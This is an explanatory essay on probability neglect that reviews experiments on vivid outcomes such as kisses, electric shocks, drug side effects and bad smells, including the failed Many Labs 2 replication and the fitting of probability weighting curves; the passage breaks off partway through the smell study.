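# Probability neglect when catastrophic outcomes are emotionally vivid

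## What it means to neglect probability, and how researchers test for it

Probability neglect is the tendency to respond to how bad an outcome would be while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. The term comes from legal scholarship. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people feeling strong emotion focus on the worst case and neglect its likelihood, and that governments under public pressure then regulate unlikely dangers too heavily. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, later applied the idea to shark attacks, toxic waste, pesticides and terrorism. The same question now comes up about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The evidence is mixed, because a large replication of one founding experiment failed, while experiments on drug side effects consistently found that people choose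 differently among vivid outcomes than among sums of money.

Suppose a traveller would pay $80 for a vaccine against an illness that causes paralysis, whether one visitor in 100,000 falls ill or one in 10,000. To insure her luggage, she would pay $1 on an airline that loses one suitcase in 1,000 and $10 on an airline that loses one in 100. The risk rises tenfold in both cases, but only the amount she would pay for luggage insurance rises with it. The horror of paralysis may have made her ignore the probabilities, but several other things could produce the same prices, and most of the difficulty in this field lies in ruling them out.

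Psychologists call feeling "affect", and they would call the paralysis an affect-rich outcome and the lost suitcase an affect-poor one. In most experiments the affect-poor outcome is a sum of money. The labels are relative. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), who compared drug side effects with monetary losses in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, note that even the affect-poor outcomes carry some feeling, only less than the affect-rich ones.

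"Neglect" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, a person neglects probability when she considers only outcomes, for instance by always choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad (the minimax rule). Raising the risk from 1% to 99% would not change her choice. Sunstein uses the loose sense. He accepts that large variations in probability "can, and often do, make a difference", but holds that under strong emotion the difference is far smaller than standard theory predicts. Someone who pays three times as much to avoid ten times the risk neglects probability only in Sunstein's sense. Much of the apparent disagreement about the evidence comes from switching between the two senses.

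### The benchmark

To show that people respond to a change in probability far less than standard theory predicts, researchers need a number. They usually use willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person says she would pay to avoid something. On the standard view, WTP to remove a small risk should be nearly proportional to the size of the risk.

Let D be the drop in a person's wellbeing if the harm happens, and p the probability that it does. The most she should pay to remove the risk is the sum c at which the certain loss of wellbeing from paying equals the expected loss from the harm, pD. For a small payment, the loss from paying is roughly c times the value to her of one dollar, so c is roughly pD divided by that value. Since neither D nor the value of a dollar depends on p, a tenfold increase in p should raise c about tenfold. The relationship is approximate because a big payment leaves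 her poorer, so each further dollar is a little harder to give up.

The benchmark puts no limit on D, so paying a high price to avoid a small risk of something dreadful, such as paralysis, is not in itself a sign of neglect. In Sunstein's example, someone might be cautious enough to pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, although the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is only 90 cents. It would suggest neglect if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the $900, because her caution could explain either payment alone but not why they are equal.

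### Why feelings might ignore the odds

The main psychological account of why vividness should matter comes from Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*. When earlier theories of choice included emotions, they were mostly ones that people expect to have later, such as regret at a bad bet. Loewenstein and colleagues call these anticipated emotions and treat them as one more consequence to weigh. They focus instead on anticipatory emotions, the fear or dread a person feels while deciding. They hypothesize that people react to a risk with both a cognitive evaluation and feelings. The evaluation takes in severity and probability roughly as textbooks describe. Feelings also depend on things the evaluation mostly leaves out, such as how soon the danger will arrive, whether the person has met it before, and how vividly she can picture it. When the two reactions conflict,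 people often act on their feelings.

Wording can make the same outcome more vivid. Loewenstein and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. The sentence "Jack sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident" stirs less emotion than one in which a lorry rolls onto Jack's car and crushes his skull, although both describe his death.

Feelings are linked to probability through mental images. A person picturing a lottery win sees much the same scene whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000,000, but a win of $10,000 looks very different from a win of $10,000,000. If feelings depend on the image, they should respond strongly to the size of the outcome and weakly to its probability. The exception is a probability of zero, because people have no reason to picture an outcome that cannot happen. Feelings would then depend on whether an outcome is possible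 rather than how probable it is.

Loewenstein and colleagues support this with laboratory studies from the 1970s in which volunteers sat through a countdown to a possible electric shock. Stronger shocks raised heart rate and skin conductance more, but the probability the experimenters stated had no effect on arousal unless it was zero. This is decent evidence about bodily fear, but it doesn't show how much people would have paid to avoid the shock. In another study, by Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee, participants priced risky investments and rated how worried each one would make them. The prices changed with the probabilities, but the worry ratings hardly did. This fits the claim that feelings are insensitive to probability, yet participants still used the odds when they named a price. The evidence for a difference between prices and worry is limited, because probability had a statistically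 significant effect on prices but not on worry, which is weaker than showing that the two effects differ. Probability neglect in choices requires feelings that are insensitive to probability and that also dominate the decision.

### A curve from probabilities to weights

To say how much a person's choices respond to probability, researchers fit a probability weighting function. This is a curve that turns each stated probability into a decision weight, the influence an outcome has on a choice because of its probability. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. Suter and colleagues use a form with two adjustable numbers:

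w(p) = d p^g / (d p^g + (1 − p)^g)

The exponent g sets sensitivity to probability, and d sets the height of the whole curve. When both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. Lowering g flattens the middle of the curve, which raises the weights on small probabilities and lowers the weights on large ones. With d held at 1, the weights for a 1% and a 10% risk are as follows.

| g | Weight at 1% | Weight at 10% | Rise |
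|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | tenfold |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.147 | sixfold |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.7-fold |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

The effect of g is easier to see in odds. A 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99 and a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, so going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11. The odds implied by the weights are multiplied by 11 to the power g, which is almost 7 at g = 0.8 and about 2 at g = 0.3. At g = 0, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 gets the same weight, so choices depend on outcomes alone, which is strict neglect. When g is between 0 and 1, the person uses the probability but through a flattened curve, which is distorted weighting.

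Suter and colleagues estimated an average g of about 0.49 when their participants chose between monetary losses and about 0.34 when they chose between drug side effects. If d were 1 in both cases, a move from 1% to 10% would raise the weight 2.7-fold for money and 1.9-fold for side effects. Both increases are far below the tenfold benchmark, and most of the shortfall for side effects also occurs for money.

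Raising the height parameter, d, can also shrink the ratio between the two weights. If g stays at 0.8 and d rises from 1 to 10, the weights become 0.20 and 0.63, a threefold rise instead of a sixfold one, because a weight cannot go above 1 and the higher curve has less room left. Suter and colleagues found d to be considerably higher for side effects than for money. A smaller ratio between two payments is therefore not enough to show that g has fallen, and researchers need more than two probabilities to tell g and d apart.

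An ordinary weighting function already predicts that people will pay less than ten times as much to remove ten times the risk. The claim about vivid outcomes is that this ratio also changes with the nature of the risk or the words used to describe it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that an ordinary weighting function does not predict such a change. Loewenstein and colleagues interpret an early experiment on electric shocks as evidence that the curve is flatter for outcomes that arouse emotion.

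### Three things vividness could do

Probability neglect occurs when the vividness of an outcome makes its probability matter less to people. It is often confused with two other effects that vividness might have, which are making the outcome seem more likely and making it matter more at every probability.

Made-up prices help to separate three effects that vividness might have. Suppose a person pays $2 to avoid a 1% chance of some dull loss and $20 to avoid a 10% chance. If vividness only makes the loss seem three times as likely, she pays as though the risks were 3% and 30%, or $6 and $60. If it only makes the loss matter five times as much, she pays $10 and $100. In both cases she pays more than before, perhaps too much, but still pays ten times as much for ten times the risk. If vividness makes probability count for less, she might pay $10 and $17. Statisticians call this an interaction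 because one factor (vividness) changes the size of the effect of another (probability).

Researchers have to compare ratios, because the benchmark is that payments rise in proportion to probability. The person to whom the vivid loss matters five times as much as the dull one raised her payment by $90 for the vivid loss and $18 for the dull one. An analyst who looked only at dollar differences would conclude that vividness had made her *more* sensitive to probability.

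Researchers have studied why vivid events seem more likely under the name of the availability heuristic. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein distinguishes this mistake in estimating probability from probability neglect, in which people don't consider probability. He concedes that the two will often be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, either would lead people to avoid flying after a televised plane crash.

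Experimenters try to keep availability from influencing participants' estimates by stating the probability, which helps but doesn't always work. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by Paul Windschitl and Elke Weber in which context changed people's sense of how likely an event was, even when credible experts had supplied a figure. A participant who reads "1%" and "10%" but believes 6% and 12% will only double her payment. She will seem to be neglecting probability even though she has weighed her own estimates correctly. The obvious check is to ask participants what probabilities they believe.

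Field evidence suggests that vividness can matter without changing beliefs. People who have lived through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. Howard Kunreuther and other researchers found that this effect remained after they controlled for how likely people thought another disaster was, so availability alone cannot explain it. The finding shows that experience raises demand for insurance, but it does not show that people neglect probability. Testing that would require comparing buyers who face different flood risks to see whether experience also makes them less sensitive to the risk.

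### Flat responses to undramatic numbers

The traveller's two purchases differed in the size of the risks as well as in how horrifying the outcomes were. Her risks of paralysis were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, while her risks of losing a suitcase were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Perhaps she cannot tell very small probabilities apart, whatever the outcome.

Many people can't distinguish between low probabilities. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied how laypeople handle the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. As Sunstein reports their results, average willingness to pay for insurance did not differ between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. It was also about the same across 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, which again is a roughly hundredfold range. The study varied the probability, not how frighteningly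 the accident was described, so the flat response did not require extra vividness.

A test of the vividness claim needs a baseline. If people pay the same to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of a gruesome cancer as a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, we can't attribute that to gruesomeness without knowing what they would pay to remove the same two risks of something milder. The smallest adequate experiment therefore has four conditions, pairing each of two outcomes with each of two probabilities, to test whether people respond less to probability when the outcome is vivid.

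Each person in the insurance study saw only one probability, which partly explains the result. Hsee, Blount and colleagues reviewed many studies in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they judged options side by side or one at a time. Their evaluability hypothesis is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Almost everyone knows that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in 1,000,000, but almost everyone who sees just one of those numbers thinks "small". Kunreuther and colleagues accept this explanation, and they found that people could tell low probabilities apart only with fairly rich context, including comparison scenarios located along the probability scale.

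People's insensitivity to differences in probability comes only partly from seeing the numbers in isolation. Sunstein cites a study of serious road injuries in which people who saw both figures would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000, whereas the benchmark is three times as much.

Averages can also mislead, because people in insurance experiments tend to split into two camps, and the average payment may not describe anyone in the sample. Some treat the risk as zero and pay little or nothing, while others pay far more than the expected loss. Schade, Kunreuther and Philipp Koellinger found this split both when they gave exact probabilities and when they left the probabilities ambiguous. Under ambiguity, a thousandfold increase in the probability of loss had almost no effect on willingness to pay, and worry affected what people would pay much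 more than their own probability estimates did, which is consistent with the risk-as-feelings account.

People who would pay nothing to avoid a small risk aren't necessarily foolish either. Sunstein allows that an individual may sensibly treat a risk of 1 in 500,000 as zero, because she lacks the information to make finer judgments and the stakes of getting it wrong are small. A regulator can't do the same, because that risk amounts to 400 expected cases across 200 million people.

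### When a flat response is an artefact or a good decision

Even an experiment with all four conditions can give a misleading result, because factors other than neglect can flatten people's responses to probability more for vivid outcomes than for dull ones, producing an apparent interaction.

The simplest alternative explanation is a ceiling on answers. If the highest option on a questionnaire is "$500 or more", a person who would pay $600 to avoid one risk and $6,000 to avoid another gives the same answer for both. Budgets also limit how much people can pay. Because people generally value avoiding the vivid outcome more, their answers about it reach the ceiling sooner and stop rising with probability, which is the same pattern the theory of neglect predicts.

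Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. If a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss worth L, buying it makes sense whenever the probability of the loss, p, exceeds C/L. For a $10 precaution against a harm the person values at $10,000, that threshold is 0.1%, so she should say yes whether the probability is 1% or 10%. For a $10 precaution against a $200 loss, the threshold is 5%, so she should say no at 1% and yes at 10%. Her answers change with probability only for the small loss, even though she has used the probability correctly in all four cases.

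Researchers can address this problem by matching the outcomes in value and asking about more than two probabilities. Suter and colleagues asked each participant how much they would pay to avoid each side effect, then used those prices to build that person's monetary gambles. If the prices were accurate, the stakes were equal, so a difference in C/L can't explain why someone treats the drugs and the money differently.

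Matching does not control for worry. People may pay to remove a risk partly so they can stop thinking about it, and Sunstein counts their worry as a real loss. One of his examples is people who avoid flying after a crash, even though they admit the danger is tiny, partly because they do not want to spend the flight afraid. If dread arises as soon as a harm is possible and then barely grows with its probability, it adds a fixed amount to the expected loss. For example, someone who values avoiding the dread at $5 and faces a $100 harm should pay $6 to remove a 1% risk and $15 to remove a 10% risk. The second payment is 2.5 times the first, although the risk is ten times as large. Their feelings are insensitive to probability, as Loewenstein and colleagues propose, but their payments are sound given those feelings. Whether this counts as neglect depends on whether one is judging the fear or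 the decision to pay.

Distrust of the stated number is even harder to rule out, particularly outside the laboratory. Sunstein grants that people who cannot assign a probability at all might do well to concentrate on the worst case, and partial distrust has much the same effect. Suppose officials put a risk at 1 in 1,000,000 in one town and 1 in 100,000 in another, and a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that the officials are badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If she averages over the two possibilities, she should act as if the risks were about 1.1 and 2 in 100,000. She should therefore pay less than twice as much to avoid the larger risk, even though the announced figures differ tenfold.

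## The kiss and electric shock experiments of 2001 and their replication

Much of the argument over probability neglect goes back to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Rottenstreich and Hsee wanted to explain why the weighting curve in prospect theory is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between. Psychologists had usually explained this shape by analogy with the senses. People notice a change more easily near a reference point, and impossibility and certainty are natural reference points for probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee kept this explanation and added a role for feelings. If people judge a gamble partly by how they feel about its outcomes, the curve should be steeper at the ends and flatter in the middle for affect-rich outcomes than for affect-poor ones.

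Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory can explain why someone would choose cash over a kiss when both are certain, but prefer a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the cash. Suppose she values the kiss at K and the cash at M. Expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so she prefers a chance p of the kiss to an equal chance of the cash if pK is greater than pM. The p cancels, which leaves her preference dependent only on K and M. Prospect theory replaces p with a weight w(p), which cancels in the same way. Her preference can reverse only if a 1% chance gets a different weight when the prize is a kiss than when it is cash.

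### A kiss or $50

In the first study, 40 people imagined choosing between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. One condition offered the chosen prize for certain, and the other offered a 1% chance of getting it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which later repeated the study, reports that 35% of the original participants chose the kiss when it was certain and 70% chose it when the chance was 1%.

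An individual's preference would flip like this only with a modest difference in probability weights. Someone who values a guaranteed kiss at $40 will prefer a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 if she gives the first chance more than 1.25 times the weight she gives the second. But nobody in the study answered both questions, so the flip is a difference between two groups of people.

The groups were small. The percentages and the reported test statistic fit two groups of 20, in which 7 people chose the kiss under certainty and 14 chose it when the outcome had a 1% chance. The p-value was 0.027, but it would have been about 0.06, above the usual cut-off for statistical significance, if one of those 14 had taken the money. The estimated effect was large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but its 95% confidence interval ran from just above zero to 1.74.

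Rottenstreich and Hsee found the same kind of reversal with two coupons of equal face value, one towards a European holiday and one towards university tuition. People valued the tuition coupon more when they were almost sure to win, and the holiday coupon more when the chance of winning was 1%. This comparison is somewhat cleaner because both prizes had a stated dollar value, whereas in the kiss study only the money did.

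The kiss study compared preferences only at a 1% chance and at certainty, so the reversal it found provides little evidence about the weighting curve between those points. Every weighting curve gives certainty a weight of 1, so the study tests only whether a 1% chance gets more weight when the prize is affect-rich. A flatter curve would give that chance more weight, but so would a curve that is higher at every probability between 0 and 100%.

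### Paying to avoid a shock

The study that matters most for the debate about fear asked participants to name prices instead of making choices. They said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment. For some, the experiment carried a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and for others, a chance of a $20 penalty. Sunstein reports that separate groups considered chances of 1%, 99% and 100%. People usually quote the medians for 1% and 99%.

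When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median price rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty and from $7 to $10 for the shock. A 99-fold increase in probability thus raised the price 18-fold for the money and 1.4-fold for the shock. Sunstein calls this the "clearest empirical confirmation" of his thesis, which is understandable because the study has the four conditions that a test of vividness needs, and 1% and 99% are easy to tell apart. People who saw only one probability still used it when the outcome was money, so the difficulty of judging a number on its own can't explain why the price for the shock rose so little.

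Sunstein also describes the penalty prices as consistent with the standard model, but the fit is loose. The expected loss from a 1% chance of a $20 penalty is 20 cents, and the median person offered five times that. Rounding may explain the gap, since few people answer a question like this with "20 cents". If they had, the price would have risen 90-fold instead of 18-fold. The 18-fold figure is therefore a rather imprecise baseline, although a better one would have made the contrast with the shock even greater.

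### From prices to decision weights

If the price someone offers is the value of the outcome times its decision weight, the ratio of two prices for the same outcome equals the ratio of their weights, because the value cancels. On this assumption, a 99% chance of losing $20 weighed 18 times as much as a 1% chance, while a 99% chance of a shock weighed only 1.4 times as much as a 1% chance.

Calculating the weights also requires the price of avoiding a certain shock. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, say that Rottenstreich and Hsee set their sums of money equal to the median price that a pilot group put on the affect-rich outcomes. Avoiding a certain shock would then be worth $20, the same as the penalty. Dividing each price by $20 gives the weights below, and the last two rows show the curve from the previous section fitted to these weights.

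| | $20 penalty | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Median price at 1% | $1 | $7 |
| Median price at 99% | $18 | $10 |
| Weight at 1% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Weight at 99% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity, g | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Height, d | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplies the true odds by 9,801 (99 times 99) and the odds implied by the weights by 9,801 to the power g. For the shock, the weights of 0.35 and 0.50 correspond to odds of 0.54 and 1, a 1.86-fold rise, so g is 0.07. For the penalty, the odds rise 171-fold, so g is 0.56.

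On these figures, the two curves are about equally high and differ almost entirely in slope. The g of 0.07 for the shock is close to strict neglect and far lower than the 0.34 that Suter and colleagues estimated for drug side effects, while the figure for money is close to their 0.49. These estimates imply that people ignore the odds of a brief shock much more thoroughly than the odds of memory loss or depression, which is a little hard to believe.

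The weights also imply errors in both directions. Avoiding a 1% chance of a $20 harm is worth 20 cents, but people offered $7. Avoiding a 99% chance is worth $19.80, but they offered $10. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, conclude from the study only that people will take excessive precautions against unlikely harms. If the curve is this flat, people will also do too little about vivid harms that are nearly certain.

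These estimates depend on the assumption that people in the shock study would have paid $20 to avoid a certain shock. If they would have paid only $10.10, the weights become about 0.69 at 1% and 0.99 at 99%, and the same formula gives a g of about 0.41 and a d of about 15. Those values describe someone with fairly ordinary sensitivity to probability who gives great weight to any chance of a shock.

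Dread that does not vary with the probability of a shock could produce the same prices, because participants were pricing an escape from the whole experiment, including the wait. If a person values avoiding the wait at $7 and the shock at about $3, she should offer about $7 when the chance of a shock is 1% and $10 when it is 99%. She would also pay only about $10 to avoid a certain shock, so the higher pilot price counts against this explanation. But the pilot price is weak evidence on its own, because it is the median answer of a different group to a hypothetical question.

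### What separate groups and medians can support

According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that when a hazard stirs strong emotions, "most people" will pay an amount that hardly varies with its probability. The study can't show this because it compares the median participants of two groups, and no participant priced the shock at both probabilities.

A median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. For example, five people might pay $0, $1, $7, $10 and $20 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, and five others might pay $2, $5, $10, $60 and $200 to avoid a 99% chance. The medians are $7 and $10, as in the study, but the averages are $7.60 and $55.40, a sevenfold rise. These answers are invented, and the real ones may have been very different. Medians are still a sensible choice for this kind of data, since a single answer of $10,000 can greatly raise an average.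 The study's medians support the claim that the typical price changed little, which is weaker than the claim that most people's prices would change little.

If the groups are large enough, random assignment should roughly balance differences in wealth and fear of shocks between them, so the probability is the likely cause of any sizeable difference in prices. Using separate groups also keeps people from noticing that the experimenter is varying the probability and adjusting their answers to look consistent. However, the experiment cannot show which people ignored the odds and which used them.

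The questions were also hypothetical, so nobody paid $7 or received a shock. A later study, *A shocking experiment*, used real shocks. Participants may have said "$7" to express dislike, with little thought about whether it was a good price. That would explain why the answers to the shock question clustered, but it would make them a poor guide to what the same people would do with their own money.

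Later accounts have overstated the result. In the abstract of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser write that the price for the shock "did not vary between a 1 and 100% chance". The median was 43% higher at 99% than at 1%, and if the pilot figure is right, the price was nearly three times as high for a certain shock as for a 1% chance. The result was therefore weak sensitivity to probability rather than strict neglect. The abstract also calls the price a willingness to accept, the amount someone would demand to undergo the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked for willingness to pay, which can differ a good deal from willingness to accept for the same harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser had given the $7 and $10 correctly in their chapter the year before.

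### The replication

In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues tried to repeat 28 published findings in psychology, including the kiss study, with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved the procedures before anyone collected data, and Klein and colleagues registered their analysis in advance. They also asked the original researchers for materials and for advice on anything that might prevent the effect from appearing. The original researchers expressed strong concerns in only one case, and Klein and colleagues dropped that finding from the project.

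Among the 7,218 people in the replication, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% chose it when the chance was 1%. The odds of choosing the kiss at 1% were 0.87 times the odds under certainty, compared with about 4.3 times in the original study. The difference in the replication was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and opposite to what the theory predicts, but it was very small, at 0.08 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13).

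The interval rules out any effect in the predicted direction, let alone one that doubles the share of people who choose the kiss. The drop of four percentage points does not justify a new theory in which vivid prizes lose their appeal as they become less likely, because with samples this big, almost any quirk of the question will produce a statistically significant difference.

A defender of the original finding could point to differences in the setting. Participants in the replication answered online, while the original may have used paper, and the kiss question was one of a series of tasks that took about half an hour. Klein and colleagues found that task order and online testing made very little difference across the 28 findings taken together, which makes these explanations less plausible but doesn't rule them out for this one question.

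Perhaps the imagined kiss stirred little emotion. The participants in that half of the project had an average age of 22, so they were not an obviously unsuitable group to ask about film stars, and half of them preferred the kiss to $50. That shows they valued it, though someone could choose the kiss for the story she could tell afterwards. Defending the theory this way requires an independent measure of how strongly people felt. Without one, a supporter could explain away any failed replication by saying that the outcome was not affect-rich enough.

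The median effect across the project's 28 findings, including the kiss study's, fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Only 15 of the findings were significant in the original direction. The kiss study's original result was surprising, came from 40 people and only just reached significance, so it was likely to shrink when replicated.

Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock study, which differed from the kiss study in three ways. It concerned a harm instead of a prize, asked for prices instead of a choice, and compared 1% with 99% instead of with certainty. Fear could make people less sensitive to probability even if desire does not. In August 2026, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an online atlas of replications, listed Many Labs 2 as the only replication of the paper and recorded the outcome as "failed". That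 label covers the whole paper, although the atlas listed no replication of the shock study or the coupon study.

Still, the failed replication should lower confidence in the shock result somewhat. Rottenstreich and Hsee derived both predictions from one theory, in which a 1% chance weighs more when the outcome is affect-rich, and the theory made no exception for pleasant outcomes. Sunstein makes no exception either, and cites the 2001 paper for his claim that vivid images of good outcomes also crowd out thoughts of probability. The best evidence now goes against him on that point. His clearest evidence on fear is a study that used hypothetical questions and found a striking contrast in medians, and another team should have repeated it long ago.

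### Valuing by feeling and by calculation

Three years after the kiss and shock experiments, the same pair proposed a more general account in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004). They distinguish valuation by calculation, in which people apply a rule to the quantities involved, from valuation by feeling, in which people consult their reaction to the thing itself. The quantity they studied was scope, meaning how much or how many of something there is.

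Hsee and Rottenstreich begin by asking how long someone who will work three hours for $30 would work for $60. She would say six hours if she calculated from the same rate of $10 an hour, but she might offer only a little more than three if she went by feeling, because $30 and $60 both feel nice.

In one of their experiments, the researchers asked people how much they would donate to save pandas. Some participants read about one panda and others about four, with each animal shown as either a plain dot or a picture. People offered considerably more for four pandas than for one when the animals were dots, but about the same amount when they were pictures. The design was the same as in the shock experiment, except that the number of animals replaced the probability and the pictures supplied the vividness.

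Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that when feeling dominates, value is nearly a step function of scope, jumping when the amount goes from nothing to something and barely changing after that. The same idea, applied to probability, would explain the shock prices quite well. A person offers nothing if there is no chance of a shock, $7 if there is a 1% chance, and only $3 more if the chance is 99%. It would not explain a second jump between 99% and certainty, which the 2001 theory predicts and the pilot price of $20 suggests, because a measure of scope such as the number of pandas has no upper limit equivalent to certainty.

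The panda result also complicates the risk-as-feelings account of fear, in which images make people sensitive to the size of an outcome but insensitive to its probability. Four pandas are a bigger outcome than one, yet the people who saw pictures hardly responded to the difference. People's feelings may depend on how bad something is for a single victim, whom they can picture, and not on how many victims there are. In that case, a vivid description would weaken people's response to the death toll as well as to the odds, and someone frightened by an unlikely disaster might pay little more to prevent one that would kill a thousand people than one that would kill ten.

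## Experiments with real shocks and real smells

Participants in the 2001 study put a price on electric shocks they did not expect to receive. Real pain might make people think harder about the odds, or it might frighten them into ignoring the odds. Gregory Berns, Monica Capra and two colleagues used real shocks in *A shocking experiment* (2007) and found that people weighted the chance of pain much as people in earlier studies had weighted the chance of losing money. A later experiment with unpleasant smells did find a difference in how people weighted probabilities for smells and for money, and its results suggest how the shock experiment could have missed such a difference.

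### Choosing between shocks

Each of the 37 participants lay in a brain scanner with electrodes on the left foot. The researchers raised the voltage from zero until the participant could feel it, and then until the participant said they could bear nothing stronger. They set the experiment's shocks at 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way from the first voltage to the second, which made the shocks roughly comparable between people with different skin and pain tolerance.

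Participants first went through 120 trials without making any decisions. In each trial, a pie chart showed the strength of a possible shock and its probability (1 in 6, 1 in 3, 2 in 3, 5 in 6 or certain), and the outcome followed eight seconds later. Participants then made 60 choices between two such lotteries, each followed by the same wait and a real outcome. One lottery always had the stronger shock, and the other had the higher chance of a shock. For example, one choice might be between a 1 in 6 chance of the 90% shock and a 1 in 3 chance of the 60% shock. Anyone who ignored probability would have picked the weaker shock all 60 times.

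To describe the choices, the researchers used a weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A lower γ flattens the curve, as a lower g does, but γ also changes the curve's height, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable. The median γ for the shocks was 0.685. For hypothetical losses of money, Tversky and Kahneman had estimated 0.69, and the economist Mohammed Abdellaoui had estimated 0.70.

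The weights are easier to compare than the parameters, so the table lists the weights for γ = 0.685 next to those from the nearly flat curve that fits the 2001 prices for an imagined shock (g = 0.07, d = 0.73).

| Chance of a shock | Weight, real shocks | Weight, imagined shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 2 in 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 5 in 6 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

As the chance rises from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6, the weight people give a real shock triples, while the weight on the 2001 curve rises by only 14%. Someone with the first set of weights would accept a shock she disliked up to 51% more to halve her chance of getting one from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, while someone with the second set would accept one she disliked only 4% more. This is good evidence that people are far from ignoring the odds of a real shock, at least when the chance is 1 in 6 or higher.

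The researchers also published results for each person, which the 2001 medians don't show. Estimates of γ ran from 0.27 to 1.03. Participants could switch between the same two shocks six times, for instance by taking the weaker one when the chances were 1 in 6 and 1 in 3 but the stronger one when the chances were 1 in 3 and 2 in 3. Expected utility theory rules this out, because one chance is half the other in both cases. Someone who ignored probability wouldn't switch either, because she would always take the weaker shock. Some switches were probably slips, but 31 of the 37 participants switched at least once. The six who never did all had a γ of about 0.6 or less, so a few of them may have paid little attention to the odds.

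Part of the measured sensitivity to probability comes from the method. The 20 lotteries can be paired in 190 ways, but participants chose only within the 60 pairs that required a choice between a stronger shock and a more likely one. For the other 130, the researchers assumed that people prefer weaker shocks and smaller chances. Forty of those pairs offer the same shock at two different chances. A person who ignored probability would have no preference between them, but the researchers still counted her as preferring the smaller chance, which keeps her estimated γ above zero.

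The experiment also could not detect a jump in dread between no chance of a shock and some chance. Both lotteries always carried some chance, so any dread caused by the mere possibility of a shock would have affected both equally. In 2001, people were instead putting a price on avoiding the risk entirely. The chances in the experiment were also all well above 1%, while most arguments about public fear involve risks far below that.

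The most serious omission is a money condition. The researchers compared people who received real shocks with people in other laboratories who had answered questions about imaginary money under different procedures. If the 37 people who received shocks had also chosen between matched sums of money, their median γ might have been 0.69 again, or 0.9.

### Smells and matched sums of money

In *Money does not stink* (2020), von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne compared real smells with real money in the same people. Sixty students in Geneva sniffed eight felt-tip pens filled with smells such as old socks, sweat and faeces, and named the most they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. An auction rule gave them a reason to be honest, because the price a person named determined only whether she paid, and the amount was drawn at random.

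For each person, the researchers chose up to four smells with different prices and built as many as 42 choices between smells, each paired with a matching choice between sums of money. Suppose someone would pay 6 francs to avoid the socks and 2 francs to avoid the cheese. A choice between a 10% chance of smelling the socks and a 60% chance of smelling the cheese would be paired with a choice between a 10% chance of losing 6 francs and a 60% chance of losing 2. The worse outcome always had the lower chance, as in the shock experiment. At the end, the researchers drew one decision at random and carried it out. They excluded 12 people from the analysis for not naming at least three different prices above zero.

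The remaining 48 participants chose the worse but less likely outcome in 72% of the money choices and 56% of the smell choices. Four of the choices between a person's worst and second-worst outcomes show the pattern.

| Chance of the worst | Chance of the second-worst | Took the worst (money) | Took the worst (smells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| 20% | 40% | 71% | 56% |
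| 60% | 80% | 58% | 31% |

The two smells are the same in every row, so the change from 85% to 31% must come from the probabilities, which rules out strict neglect. But people were more reluctant, sometimes much more, to risk the worse outcome when it was a smell than when it was a loss of money. Of the 32 people with four usable smells, 27 preferred a 10% chance of losing their second-largest sum to a 99% chance of losing their smallest. Only 15 made the same choice with smells, while the other 17 accepted a 99% chance of the mildest one.

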